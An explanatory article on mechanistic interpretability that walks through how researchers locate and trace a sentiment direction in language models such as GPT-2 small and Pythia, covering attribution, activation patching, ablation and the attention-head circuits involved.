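# How language models compute sentiment and factual attributes: the published tracings

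## What it means to trace a direction to the components that write it

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activation vectors. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes, have found that a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector can track whether a text is favourable or hostile, or which sport an athlete plays, if the weights are chosen well. These weights define a direction in the space of activations.

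A direction alone doesn't show how the information got there, so a few studies also traced which parts of the model put it there, at which word, and which later parts use it. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2024) traces the sentiment of a text through several models. Other studies trace the recall of facts, such as which company owns Beats Music, and much of the later work on recall builds on *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings et al., 2023). In both cases, the model gathers information at an intermediate point in the text, a comma or the end of a name, and later layers read it from there.

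### The parts of a transformer

The models in these studies are all transformers that process text from left to right. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000, and the name "Pietro Mennea" takes up four of its tokens: Piet, ro, Men, nea. Every token has a position, and at every position the model keeps a running vector. This vector starts out as the embedding, which depends only on the token and its place in the text. Each layer then adds two things to it, the output of its attention heads and the output of its MLP layer (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron). In the notation of Geva and colleagues, for one position at layer ℓ:

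x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is the attention output and m(ℓ) the MLP output. The running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the components communicate only through it. A component "writes" when it adds its output to the stream, and "reads" when its input weights pick something out of the stream. Nothing in the stream gets overwritten. A later component can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding the opposite vector, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

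The final vector at any position is a sum. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, the sum has 157 terms: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. For each position it writes to, a head compares a "query" vector there with a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one, and uses the comparisons to compute weights that sum to one. These weights determine where the head copies from. The head then multiplies the vector at each of these positions by a fixed matrix, which determines what it copies, and adds up the results according to the weights. If A is the table of weights and W the matrix, the output at position i is the sum over j of A(i,j) · W · x(j), where x(j) is the vector the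 head receives at position j. Where a head copies from is separable from what it copies. For example, a head might put nearly all its weight on the word "great" and pass on the word's tone but not its spelling. An earlier component can therefore influence a head by altering either what it copies or where it copies from.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the output to the residual stream. It can use information about the rest of the sentence only if an attention head has already brought that information to that position.

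To predict the next token, the model rescales the final vector at the last position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Each token has its own row in the matrix, so its logit measures the rescaled vector along the direction of that row.

Researchers can also apply the same matrix to a vector from the middle of the model, as if it came from the last layer, and list the tokens with the highest scores. This is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. When Geva and colleagues did this at the last token of the name "Iron Man" in layer 40 of a 48-layer GPT-2, the list included Marvel, Ultron, comics and Stark. The method is a convenient way to see what a vector contains, but the result is only an interpretation, and it assumes that the middle layers use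 roughly the same coordinates as the last.

### Three claims about a direction

Let d be a direction, meaning a vector of length one in the residual stream. The projection of a vector x onto d is the number x · d, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A concept is linearly represented if this number tracks it, for instance by being high on favourable texts and low on hostile ones. The idea that models represent concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis, though researchers do not all mean the same thing by it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features lie approximately along directions, from a strong version, in which all or the vast majority do. The tracings need only the weak version to hold for the concept being traced.

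Even for a single concept, the statement that a model has a sentiment direction is ambiguous between three claims.

Saying that a model has a sentiment direction may mean that an observer can read sentiment off the direction. To show this, researchers collect texts with known labels, compute the projections of the model's activations onto the direction, and check whether favourable and hostile texts have different projections. The result is a correlation, which could hold even if the rest of the model didn't use the projections.

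Tracing a direction d may mean showing that changing the activation vector's projection onto d changes the output. The researcher shifts the vector only along d in the middle of a run and checks the prediction. If the model now classifies a positive review as negative, some later computation depends on the value along d. But the researcher set that value, so the experiment does not show how it arises in an ordinary run.

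It may also mean that particular components write the direction, in the sense that a certain head adds a vector with a large projection onto d at a certain word. Only this claim is a tracing, and a full tracing also identifies the later components that read what the head wrote. Tigges and colleagues collected evidence for all three claims about sentiment, but the evidence comes from several models.

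### Adding up the contributions

Since the residual stream is a sum, its projection onto d is a sum too:

x_final · d = x_embedding · d + Σ (head output · d) + Σ (MLP output · d)

The sums run over all the heads and MLP layers that have written at that position so far, and "final" means the layer where one measures. This method, called direct attribution, needs only one run of the model and involves no approximation.

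Take a toy model with one head, one MLP layer and a stream of only two entries, and let d = (0.6, 0.8).

| Component | What it adds | Projection onto d |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Attention head | (0, 2) | 1.6 |
| MLP layer | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |
| Final vector | (0, 2.5) | 2.0 |

The head supplied most of the value, and the MLP layer contributed a small amount of the opposite sign. A component's contribution depends on the direction of its output as well as its length. The MLP output is a longer vector than the embedding, but it contributes little because it is almost perpendicular to d.

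*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) splits a head's contribution further, by source token. This is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. If the head in the toy model got (0, 1.5) from the word "great" and (0, 0.5) from "movie", its contribution of 1.6 divides into 1.2 and 0.4.

When d is the unembedding row of a possible answer, the method is called direct logit attribution. The model rescales the final vector before computing the logits, by an amount that depends on the whole vector, so the contributions add up only if one holds the scale fixed. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, held it fixed for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They found that replacing one component's output changed the scale little, but warned that this may not hold for components in the last few layers.

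A more basic limit is that the sum credits only the component that wrote the vector, even if that component depended on the outputs of others. Suppose an attention head moves information about "not" to a position where an MLP layer combines it with information about "good" and adds a vector that points towards negative sentiment. Direct attribution gives all the credit for that vector to the MLP layer and none to the head, whose role can only be found by intervening on the model.

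### Swapping activations between two prompts

This example uses two prompts, "This movie was great. I found it very" and "This movie was terrible. I found it very", so that the next token has to be a verdict. The prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions match. The logit difference, which measures the output, is the average logit of a set of favourable next words minus the average logit of a set of unfavourable ones. In this example, it is +3 for the first prompt and −3 for the second (the figures are invented).

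In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the "great" prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the "terrible" prompt but replaces one activation, such as the output of one head at one position, with its saved value from the first run. Everything after that point runs as usual. If the logit difference rises from −3 to 0, this activation has closed half of the gap between the prompts. Repeating the swap for every head, layer and position shows where the model carries the difference between "great" and "terrible".

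An activation patching map shows only the effects of the difference between the two prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that patching misses components that respond to what the prompts share. If both prompts are about a film, a head that detects this produces the same output in both runs, so swapping its output has no effect, even if the model depends on that head.

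Directional patching replaces only the part of the activation along d. Suppose the vector in the "terrible" run is (1, −2), whose projection onto the toy model's d is −1.0, and the vector in the "great" run has projection 2.0. The patch adds 3.0 times d to the "terrible" vector, which gives (2.8, 0.4). The projection is now 2.0, and the part at right angles to d is unchanged. This tests the direction more narrowly than swapping the whole vector, which would also transfer everything else that differs between the two words.

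What patching shows depends on which run receives the patch. With "great" as the reference prompt, copying its activations into the "terrible" run is called denoising and shows which activations are enough to restore the favourable verdict. Noising copies "terrible" activations into the "great" run and shows which ones the verdict needs. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. If two heads each carry the tone to the end and either one is enough, corrupting only one changes nothing, so noising misses both heads while denoising finds both. If the verdict needs both heads, restoring only one has no effect, so only noising finds them.

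Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) express this as a formula in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The noising score equals the denoising score plus an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. If both heads are necessary and the verdict is scored 1 or 0, denoising gives 0 and noising gives 1, so the interaction is 1. If either head suffices, the interaction is −1. In their experiments, which did not cover sentiment, the two scores ranked attention heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996) on a grammar task whose prompts differ in whether one word is singular or plural. On a task that replaced the names in a sentence with unrelated ones, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was only 0.15.

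Ablation needs only one prompt. The researcher runs "This movie was great", sets a component's output to zero or to its average over many texts, and checks whether the verdict is still favourable. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average level of their inputs. Using the average removes what varies across the texts and keeps what they share, so an average over favourable reviews alone would keep the favourable tone. Ablation can also remove only the direction d. In the toy model, removing d from the final vector changes (0, 2.5) to (−1.2, 0.9), whose projection onto d is zero.

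None of this shows which component feeds which. Suppose head A copies the tone of the adjective to the full stop, and head B, several layers later, copies it from the full stop to the end of the prompt. Patching A changes the input of every later component that has access to the full stop, while path patching changes only B's input. From the vector that B receives at the full stop, the researcher subtracts A's output in the "terrible" run and adds A's output in the "great" run. All other components still receive the old value. If the logit difference changes, B uses A's output. The researcher can also restrict the change to B's queries, keys or values to find out whether A affects where B attends or what it copies.

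Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended it to whole sets of paths in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). They tested a simple account of how a two-layer model without MLP layers continues repeated text. When they kept only the paths that are important under this account, it explained just 28.2% of the effect. Including some neighbouring paths raised that to 48.6%. The method tests where a behaviour is located but does not reveal what the components on the path compute.

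### Direct and total effect

A component's total effect is the change in the output when we patch the component and let everything after it recompute. Its direct effect is the part that comes from its own addition to the final vector, with every later component held as it was before the patch. Its indirect effect is the rest, which runs through other components. For logits, direct attribution measures a component's direct contribution, and ordinary activation patching measures its total effect. Usage varies a little. Wang and colleagues, for example, let direct paths pass through MLP layers but not through other heads.

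A component's direct and total effects can differ widely. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads copy the name to the output and have a large direct effect. Another group steers the copying heads away from "John". A search for direct effects alone would miss this second group, though the model depends on it. Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question. They found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect, but total effects were only loosely correlated with direct effects. One head in layer 24 had a very large total effect, nearly all of it through the heads that later select the letter. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the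 researchers could not satisfactorily explain.

Compensation can shrink a total effect. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small, other heads that don't normally contribute to the task replaced part of the lost contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backup heads replaced about 70% of it. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 10 to a logit would lower the logit by only about 3.

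For information stored partway through a text, a head's contribution to d has to be measured separately from its direct effect on the answer. A head that writes sentiment at a comma can contribute a lot to d there, but it adds nothing to the vector at the last position, where the model makes its prediction, so its direct effect on the answer is zero. Tracing such a head requires measuring what it writes at the comma, then using patching to find which later heads carry that information to the last position.

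## The sentiment direction and the circuit that uses it in GPT-2 small

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues first described the sentiment direction in an October 2023 preprint, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, and published a revised version at the BlackboxNLP workshop a year later. In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever had found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a language model older than the transformer. A single neuron is the simplest kind of direction because it has only one non-zero weight. Tigges and colleagues had to fit their directions to examples because those directions have many non-zero weights.

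### The film-review prompts

The examples follow the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb are either both positive, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both negative, such as "horrible" and "hated". There are 85 adjectives, 55 for fitting and 30 for testing, and eight verbs. The logit difference compares five positive next words (great, amazing, awesome, good, perfect) with five negative ones (terrible, awful, bad, horrible, disgusting). The task was the simplest the researchers could think of that even their smallest models could do by predicting the next word.

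They fitted a separate direction in each layer, using the residual stream at the adjective, and held out the verbs for testing. Each direction was therefore fitted to 55 words in one sentence template. With so little data, it could easily reflect a quirk of the template, so the tests on other kinds of text matter more than the tests on the template.

### Five ways to fit a direction

The mean difference is the average activation over the favourable adjectives minus the average over the hostile ones. Logistic regression uses the same labels and fits a weight vector w to make 1 / (1 + exp(−w · a)) close to 1 when the activation a comes from a favourable adjective and close to 0 when it comes from a hostile one. The direction is w divided by its length.

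Two of the methods don't use the labels. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters, and the direction runs from one cluster's average to the other's. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the activations vary most. If either method finds sentiment, sentiment must be among the largest differences between these words in the model's activations.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger had developed with other colleagues, is the only one of the five that takes the model's predictions into account. It turns directional patching into a search. For a pair of prompts, one favourable and one hostile, it swaps the projections onto a candidate direction θ, so that the activation a_p in the favourable run becomes

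a_p − (a_p · θ) θ + (a_n · θ) θ

where a_n is the activation from the hostile run. Gradient descent then adjusts θ until the swap pushes the logit difference as far as possible towards the opposite verdict. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit to its dataset and push activations outside their normal range, and they ran the simpler methods partly as a check on it.

### Do the methods agree?

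Tigges and colleagues describe the similarity between the fitted directions as extremely high and conclude that they are all noisy approximations of a single direction. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 100% for identical directions and 0% for perpendicular ones. The table gives their figures for the first layer of five models: GPT-2 small, Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI), Qwen (Alibaba), Gemma (Google) and StableLM (Stability AI).

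| Model | DAS and k-means | DAS and logistic regression | K-means and mean difference | Logistic regression and mean difference | Fitted and random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 72.6% | 87.1% | 83.1% | 99.1% | 0.5–2.4% |
| Pythia-2.8b | 82.4% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 99.9% | 0.2–1.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B | 58.5% | 80.3% | 69.9% | 100.0% | 3.1–5.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 55.0% | 51.1% | 84.9% | 81.4% | 0.7–2.4% |
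| StableLM-3B | 29.5% | 68.8% | 49.5% | 99.9% | 1.3–2.0% |

Every pair of fitted directions is far more similar than chance would predict. In GPT-2 small, all ten pairs have cosine similarities between 73% and 99%, so it seems fair to claim that the methods find one direction. In StableLM-3B, the DAS and k-means directions have a cosine similarity of 29.5%, which puts them 73 degrees apart. In Gemma-2B, the k-means and logistic regression directions reach only 45.8%, and the DAS direction is not much closer to either.

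If the methods differed only because of noise, with each returning the true direction plus an independent error, the two StableLM directions with a cosine of 0.295 would each have a cosine of about 0.54 with the true one, an angle of 57 degrees. For the least similar pair in GPT-2 small, the angle would be about 32 degrees. The errors are probably not independent, since all the methods use the same words, but "noisy" still understates how much the StableLM directions differ.

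Judging from the k-means column, some of the disagreement may come from how k-means groups the words. If its two clusters contained exactly the favourable and the hostile adjectives, k-means would return the mean difference. In StableLM-3B the k-means and mean-difference directions have a cosine of only 49.5%, so k-means must have grouped the words partly by something other than sentiment.

### Reading sentiment off ordinary text

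To test whether the direction also tracks sentiment outside the template, the researchers used OpenWebText, an open re-creation of GPT-2's training data. They projected tokens from it onto the k-means direction in GPT-2 small's first layer, divided the range of values into 20 equal bands and sampled 20 tokens from each. GPT-4 then labelled each token as positive, neutral or negative, given about 20 tokens of context. The labels were mostly negative at one end of the range, mostly neutral across a wide middle and mostly positive at the other end.

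The researchers also took the 0.1% of tokens with the highest projections and the 0.1% with the lowest, and counted how often the projection's sign matched GPT-4's label. In the preprint, the match rate for GPT-2 small ranges from 78% with k-means to 89% with logistic regression. The researchers checked GPT-4's labels only cursorily by hand. The published version gives different figures for GPT-2 small and prints the identical table for Pythia-2.8b, so one of the two tables is presumably a mistake.

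The results for Gemma-2B don't have this problem. The k-means direction matches GPT-4 on 92.8% of the extreme tokens and the DAS direction on 92.9%, although the cosine similarity between them is only 55%. Two quite different directions can therefore classify sentiment equally well, so this test can't show which one the rest of the model uses.

How well a direction carries over to other words also depends on the layer. In layers 1 to 9 of GPT-2 small, the two k-means clusters fitted to the training adjectives sorted the held-out adjectives and the verbs without error. Accuracy was lower on adverbs. In prompts of the form "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination. The traveller felt very", it was at chance in the embedding and peaked at 84.2% in layer 6. After the final layer, accuracy on the adjectives themselves fell to 33.3%. By then the vectors evidently no longer split mainly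 by sentiment, perhaps because they mainly hold a prediction of the next word.

### Changing the verdict along one direction

To find out which directions the model uses, Tigges and colleagues ran directional patching on Pythia-1.4b with two sets of prompts. The first used the film-review template with held-out adjectives, and the second used phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews in which people have rated every phrase. From the treebank, they kept the phrases that the model classified correctly and made 460 pairs, each with a positive and a negative phrase of the same token length. They added "Review Sentiment:" after each phrase and measured the logit difference between "Positive" and "Negative".

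The table shows the average change in the logit difference and the share of verdicts that flip. The change is scaled so that 50% brings the logit difference to zero and 100% reverses its sign without changing its size.

| Direction | Template: change | Template: flipped | Treebank: change | Treebank: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| DAS, 2 dimensions | 110.4% | 95.5% | 42.8% | 49.0% |
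| DAS, 3 dimensions | 110.2% | 95.5% | 35.9% | 39.4% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Each figure is for the best layer, which somewhat overstates how well all the methods work. Even so, the directions they find have a much larger effect than random ones. With any of the methods, swapping activations along a single direction, in a space of many hundreds of dimensions, reverses most of the model's sentiment predictions on the template.

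The results vary more between methods on the Treebank. DAS flips more than half of the sentiment predictions, which Tigges and colleagues call a remarkable generalisation from a handful of toy sentences. The k-means direction flips about one in seven, and logistic regression does little better. DAS may have come closest to the direction that later layers use, while the other methods transfer only part of the relevant difference. Or, because its training rewards any change in the prediction, DAS may have found a direction that also changes the output in another way. Overfitting to the template alone would not carry over to real reviews, but the table doesn't show which of the other two explanations is right.

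The swap worked best on the Treebank in layers near the middle of the models. If the direction were just a property of the word embeddings, the swap would probably work best at the start. The researchers speculate that models form more abstract concepts in their middle layers.

DAS can also search for a plane or a larger subspace and swap everything inside it. On the Treebank, each added dimension made the result worse. Tigges and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, where more dimensions improved the fit to the training adjectives but not the results on short stories about characters' moods. They take this as evidence that the sentiment shared across tasks is one-dimensional. But the search was trained on 55 adjectives in one frame, so it would miss any second dimension that matters only in real reviews.

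Ablation gave the largest effect on real text. The researchers chose 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative IMDB film reviews, most of them several sentences long, that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. They then ablated the DAS direction at every token in every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. In a similar experiment on the Treebank, removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%, so the drop depends on which direction is removed.

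The interventions differ, so this result isn't necessarily stronger than the 53.5% of flipped Treebank classifications, although it looks stronger. The patch changes the projection in a single layer, so later layers can restore the sentiment from other information in the vectors, whereas ablation in every layer prevents this.

The researchers also steered GPT-2 small by adding multiples of the sentiment direction to the first layer while the model continued an enthusiastic film review. As they steered more strongly towards negative sentiment, the continuations gradually became more hostile but stayed fairly coherent. They used only one prompt, so this is more of an illustration than a test.

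### Tracing the nine heads

These experiments show that the model's verdict depends on the sentiment direction. Tigges and colleagues then returned to GPT-2 small and the film-review template, and worked backwards from the answer to find the components involved. They name each attention head by its layer and its number in that layer, counting from zero, so 7.1 is head 1 in layer 7.

The researchers used path patching to test whether heads at the last word, "is", attend directly to the adjective and the verb and copy their sentiment. They looked for heads whose output affects the logit difference through the final vector. Four heads changed it by at least 5%: 8.5, 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4.

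They then looked at where these heads attend, weighting the attention to each position by the size of the vector the head copies from it. Heads 10.1 and 10.4 attend mainly to the adjective and the verb, as one would expect. Head 8.5 attends mainly to the second "movie", in "This movie is", and head 9.2 attends to both it and the adjective.

The word "movie" is neutral, so if head 8.5 gets sentiment from the second "movie", an earlier component must have put it there. The first "movie" could not carry this sentiment because it comes before the adjective. The researchers repeated the path patching with 8.5 and 9.2 as the receiving heads and found that two heads in layer 7, 7.1 and 7.5, feed them. Both attend from the second "movie" back to the adjective and the verb. Changing only what they pass to 8.5 and 9.2 shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4%. The same test at other positions had no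 comparable effect, so the second "movie" is a summary position.

With a lower cutoff, three more heads turned up in the same roles, which brings the total to nine.

| Heads | Copy from | Write to |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | adjective and verb | second "movie" |
| 8.5, 9.10 | second "movie" | "is" |
| 9.2 | second "movie" and adjective | "is" |
| 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | adjective and verb | "is" |

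The sentiment of "incredible" reaches the answer by two routes. Heads in layers 10 and 11 read it directly from "incredible". Heads in layers 6 and 7 copy it to "movie", and heads in layers 8 and 9 read it from there. The second route works because the heads that read from "movie" are in later layers than the heads that write to it.

Ordinary activation patching gave consistent results. Patching the combined output of all the heads in a layer mattered only at the second "movie". The residual stream at that word was important in layers 8 and 9, where heads 8.5, 9.2 and 9.10 read it.

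The model's sentiment prediction did not depend on the outputs of other components at the adjective and the verb, which suggests that the sentiment of these words comes from their embeddings. The embeddings do contain it, since those of positive and negative adjectives separate along their first two principal components, and verbs not used in the fit fall on the expected sides.

Tigges and colleagues also patched the whole circuit at the adjective and the verb, first along the sentiment direction only and then along all directions. Patching the sentiment direction alone flipped 58.3% of the verdicts and reduced the logit difference by 54.8%. Patching all directions flipped 97% of the verdicts and reduced the logit difference by 75%. The sentiment direction accounts for more than half of the circuit's effect by either measure, and the researchers conclude that it is responsible for most of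 what the circuit does. But nearly four in ten verdicts flip only under the full patch, so the heads must also copy useful information from outside the sentiment direction.

The experiment applies to the adjective and the verb, where the sentiment originates. It does not measure how much of the output of heads 7.1 and 7.5 at "movie" lies along the sentiment direction. The evidence for that step is that the two heads attend to the sentiment words and that the later heads depend on their output.

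### How negation reverses the projection

A circuit that copied the sentiment of single words would classify "not good" as positive. The template contains no negations, so this problem never arises there. To study negation, the researchers projected the residual stream in every layer of GPT-2 small onto the k-means direction from the first layer, using the text "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." In the first layers, "fail" and "doubt" have negative projections and "like" has a positive one. A few layers later, all three have changed sign.

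They repeated this with 27 short examples and compared the projection at the negated word in the first and tenth layers. With the logistic regression direction, the sign flipped in all 27, and the median change was 86% of the original value. The sign flipped in 26 examples with DAS and with k-means, in 24 with the mean difference, and in 21 with PCA, which had a median change of only 44%. These results measure only the projection, so they don't show that later layers use the new value.

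An MLP layer could make such a change at "doubt" once a head has brought information about "don't" there. Each neuron in the layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, so one can compare each vector with the sentiment direction. In GPT-2 small, most of these vectors are almost at right angles to the sentiment direction, but a few overlap with it far more than the rest.

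Tigges and colleagues looked up what activates some of these outliers. Neuron 671 in layer 5 is active on negative words that follow contractions such as "didn't". Neuron 1237 in layer 6 is active on "but" after "not bad". Neuron 828 in the same layer is active on "however" and "on the other hand" after something negative. Neuron 1605 in layer 3 (L3N1605 in their notation) is active on "hesitate" after a negation.

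They traced L3N1605 back to its inputs with direct attribution, comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". Most of the difference in its input at "hesitate" came from three heads (1.0, 3.10 and 3.11) and the layer 2 MLP. Head 1.0 attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but doesn't if it is "always". Only a few neurons in that MLP contributed. One of them, neuron 1154, is generally active on words like "no", "not" and "don't". In the sentence with "not", it is active on "not" but inactive on "hesitate", whereas in the sentence with "always" it is active on "hesitate".

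The likely sequence is that head 1.0 carries information about "not" to the later word in layer 1, this changes how neurons in layer 2 respond, and L3N1605 then adds its vector, which has a large component along the sentiment axis. This is the paper's most detailed account of how the direction gets its value at a particular word. The researchers call these examples anecdotal, and they did not switch off any of the neurons to see whether the projection would still flip. They also acknowledge that they hardly studied MLP layers and focused almost entirely on attention heads. The nine-head circuit therefore describes how sentiment moves between words, and much less is known about how the model computes sentiment that depends on several words together.

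In *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought*, Gagne and Dayan (2023) trained small models on GPT-2's hidden states from 2 million Reddit sentences to predict, at each word, how positive or negative the sentence would turn out to be. The prediction often changed sharply at "but", before the rest of the sentence had appeared. GPT-2's activations therefore contain information about a likely reversal by that point, which fits with neurons that respond to "but" and "however". Gagne and Dayan did not look for the components responsible.

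Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, patched the model one layer at a time. Swapping a sentiment word had its largest effects in layers 0 to 3, while changes of context such as negation and sarcasm mattered mostly in layers 8 to 11. That seems later than the sign changes in the 27 examples. However, Hatua measured the effect on a classifier applied to the final layer, and the activations in a late layer already include the results of earlier ones, so a large effect there doesn't show that the late layers processed the context. The paper is also inconsistent about whether it tested 14 or 15 types of context, so its percentages need some caution.

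### One axis or two?

The sentiment direction has a positive end and a negative end. One might suspect that the model really has two separate directions, one for positive and one for negative sentiment, and that the fitting methods return the difference between them. Tigges and colleagues answer that this distinction is not well defined. They found another direction that corresponds to emotionally charged words of either kind. Call it v, and call the sentiment direction s. Then

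p = v + s  and  n = v − s

are a "positive" and a "negative" direction, and from p and n one can recover v = (p + n)/2 and s = (p − n)/2. Both pairs describe the same plane, just as one can give a position on a map by north and east or by northeast and northwest.

The algebra settles the description but doesn't show whether the whole plane is needed. If a review praises the acting and condemns the plot, the praise and blame cancel along s, so its projection looks like that of a neutral text. Along v, the same review stands out as emotional. Adding a second dimension to DAS didn't help on the Treebank, but the task there was to choose between "Positive" and "Negative", so the model never had to distinguish a mixed review from a neutral one.

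Several later studies looked at where neutral texts lie. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) computed a sentiment direction as the mean difference between positive and negative sentences in a sentence-embedding model, which turns a whole sentence into one vector. Projections onto this direction had a rank correlation of 0.64 to 0.70 with human ratings, even when the direction came from a collection that included Danish hymns and the test sentences were Facebook posts. But neutral sentences lay to one side of the straight line between the negative and positive ones, so the three groups formed a curve.

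*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar shape for emotions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Neutral emotions sit at the point of a V, with positive and negative ones along its two arms. Human ratings of valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal (how intense it is) form the same pattern. The match between the models' arrangement and such ratings was statistically significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. Arousal would be a natural interpretation of v, since strongly positive and strongly negative words both tend to be intense. But arousal is harder to read from isolated words. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), the correlation between projections of single words and human arousal ratings peaked at 0.23.

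If valence and arousal are separate, the choice of examples affects which direction a method finds. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) argues that fitting to positive and negative labels mixes the two, for instance when the negative examples are more agitated than the positive ones. It instead builds an axis from the averages of nine emotion categories. That axis is almost perpendicular to directions fitted to contrasting pairs, with a mean absolute cosine of 0.038. In the table for the five models above, random directions do about as well. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that any reasonable method finds the same sentiment direction, although the comparison involves other models and other ways of choosing examples.

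Tigges and colleagues also suggested that the direction they found might be only the main component shared by several more specific sentiment directions. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. They had GPT-4o write good and bad versions of 221 events, each in four tones and for four kinds of reader, which made 3,536 texts. For each matched pair, they subtracted the bad version's activation from the good version's.

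Averaged over many events, these differences pointed almost the same way regardless of tone or audience, with median cosines between 0.953 and 0.975. But the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of individual differences. Some of the remainder must reflect the different wording of the two texts, and part of it depended systematically on tone and audience. When Du and colleagues steered Llama along the components for tone, with the shared direction removed, blind judges chose the steered text as the better match for the target tone in 92.8% of comparisons. The text kept the requested positive or negative sentiment in 98.7% of cases.

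## Sentiment stored at commas, periods and names

In GPT-2 small, part of a film review's sentiment reaches the answer through the neutral word "movie". Tigges and colleagues found that this happens more in Pythia-2.8b, where commas and periods hold much of the sentiment. They call this pattern the summarization motif. The model gathers information at a summary position, a token with no sentiment of its own, and its later predictions depend on what is stored there.

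BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has a token like this by design. Its developers added a special marker to every text and trained the model to classify the text from the vector at that marker. Pythia came to use the comma this way during training, without anyone designating it for that purpose.

### Two guests and a party

To study the pattern, the researchers wrote short stories about two people with opposite tastes. One story begins "Carl hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible." The next sentence is about Jack, who "loves parties, and joins them whenever possible". Both are then invited to a grand gala, and the prompt ends with "Jack feels very". The logit difference is the logit of "excited" minus the logit of "nervous", so it should be positive for Jack and negative for Carl. Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model they tried that could do this task.

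Every story contains "loves", "joins", "hates" and "avoids" once each, so a model can't get the answer by adding up the sentiment of the words, as it could with the film reviews. It has to find the preference of the person in the last sentence. The stories draw on 13 first names. Half the stories end with the first person mentioned and half with the second.

Each story has a second version with the two people's preferences swapped, so that Carl loves parties and Jack hates them. The names, length and comma positions stay the same.

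### From the comma to the name to the answer

As in GPT-2 small, the researchers worked backwards from the answer with path patching. Heads 12.2, 14.4, 17.19, 20.10 and 22.5 had the largest effect on the logit difference through the final vector. At the last word, "very", these heads attend most to the second "Jack" or to "feels". Neither word is about liking parties, so earlier components must have moved that information there.

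From "Jack" and "feels", the important heads attend most to the comma after "Jack loves parties", which comes 19 tokens before the second "Jack".

| Copy from | Write to | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| "Jack loves parties" | the comma after it | not identified |
| the comma | second "Jack" and "feels" | 12.2, 12.17, 14.4, 20.10 |
| second "Jack" and "feels" | "very" | 12.2, 14.4, 17.19, 20.10, 22.5 |

Heads 12.2, 14.4 and 20.10 appear in two rows because each can copy from the comma to "Jack" and from "Jack" to "very". But a head can't carry the same information through both steps, because its output enters the residual stream only after its layer has run.

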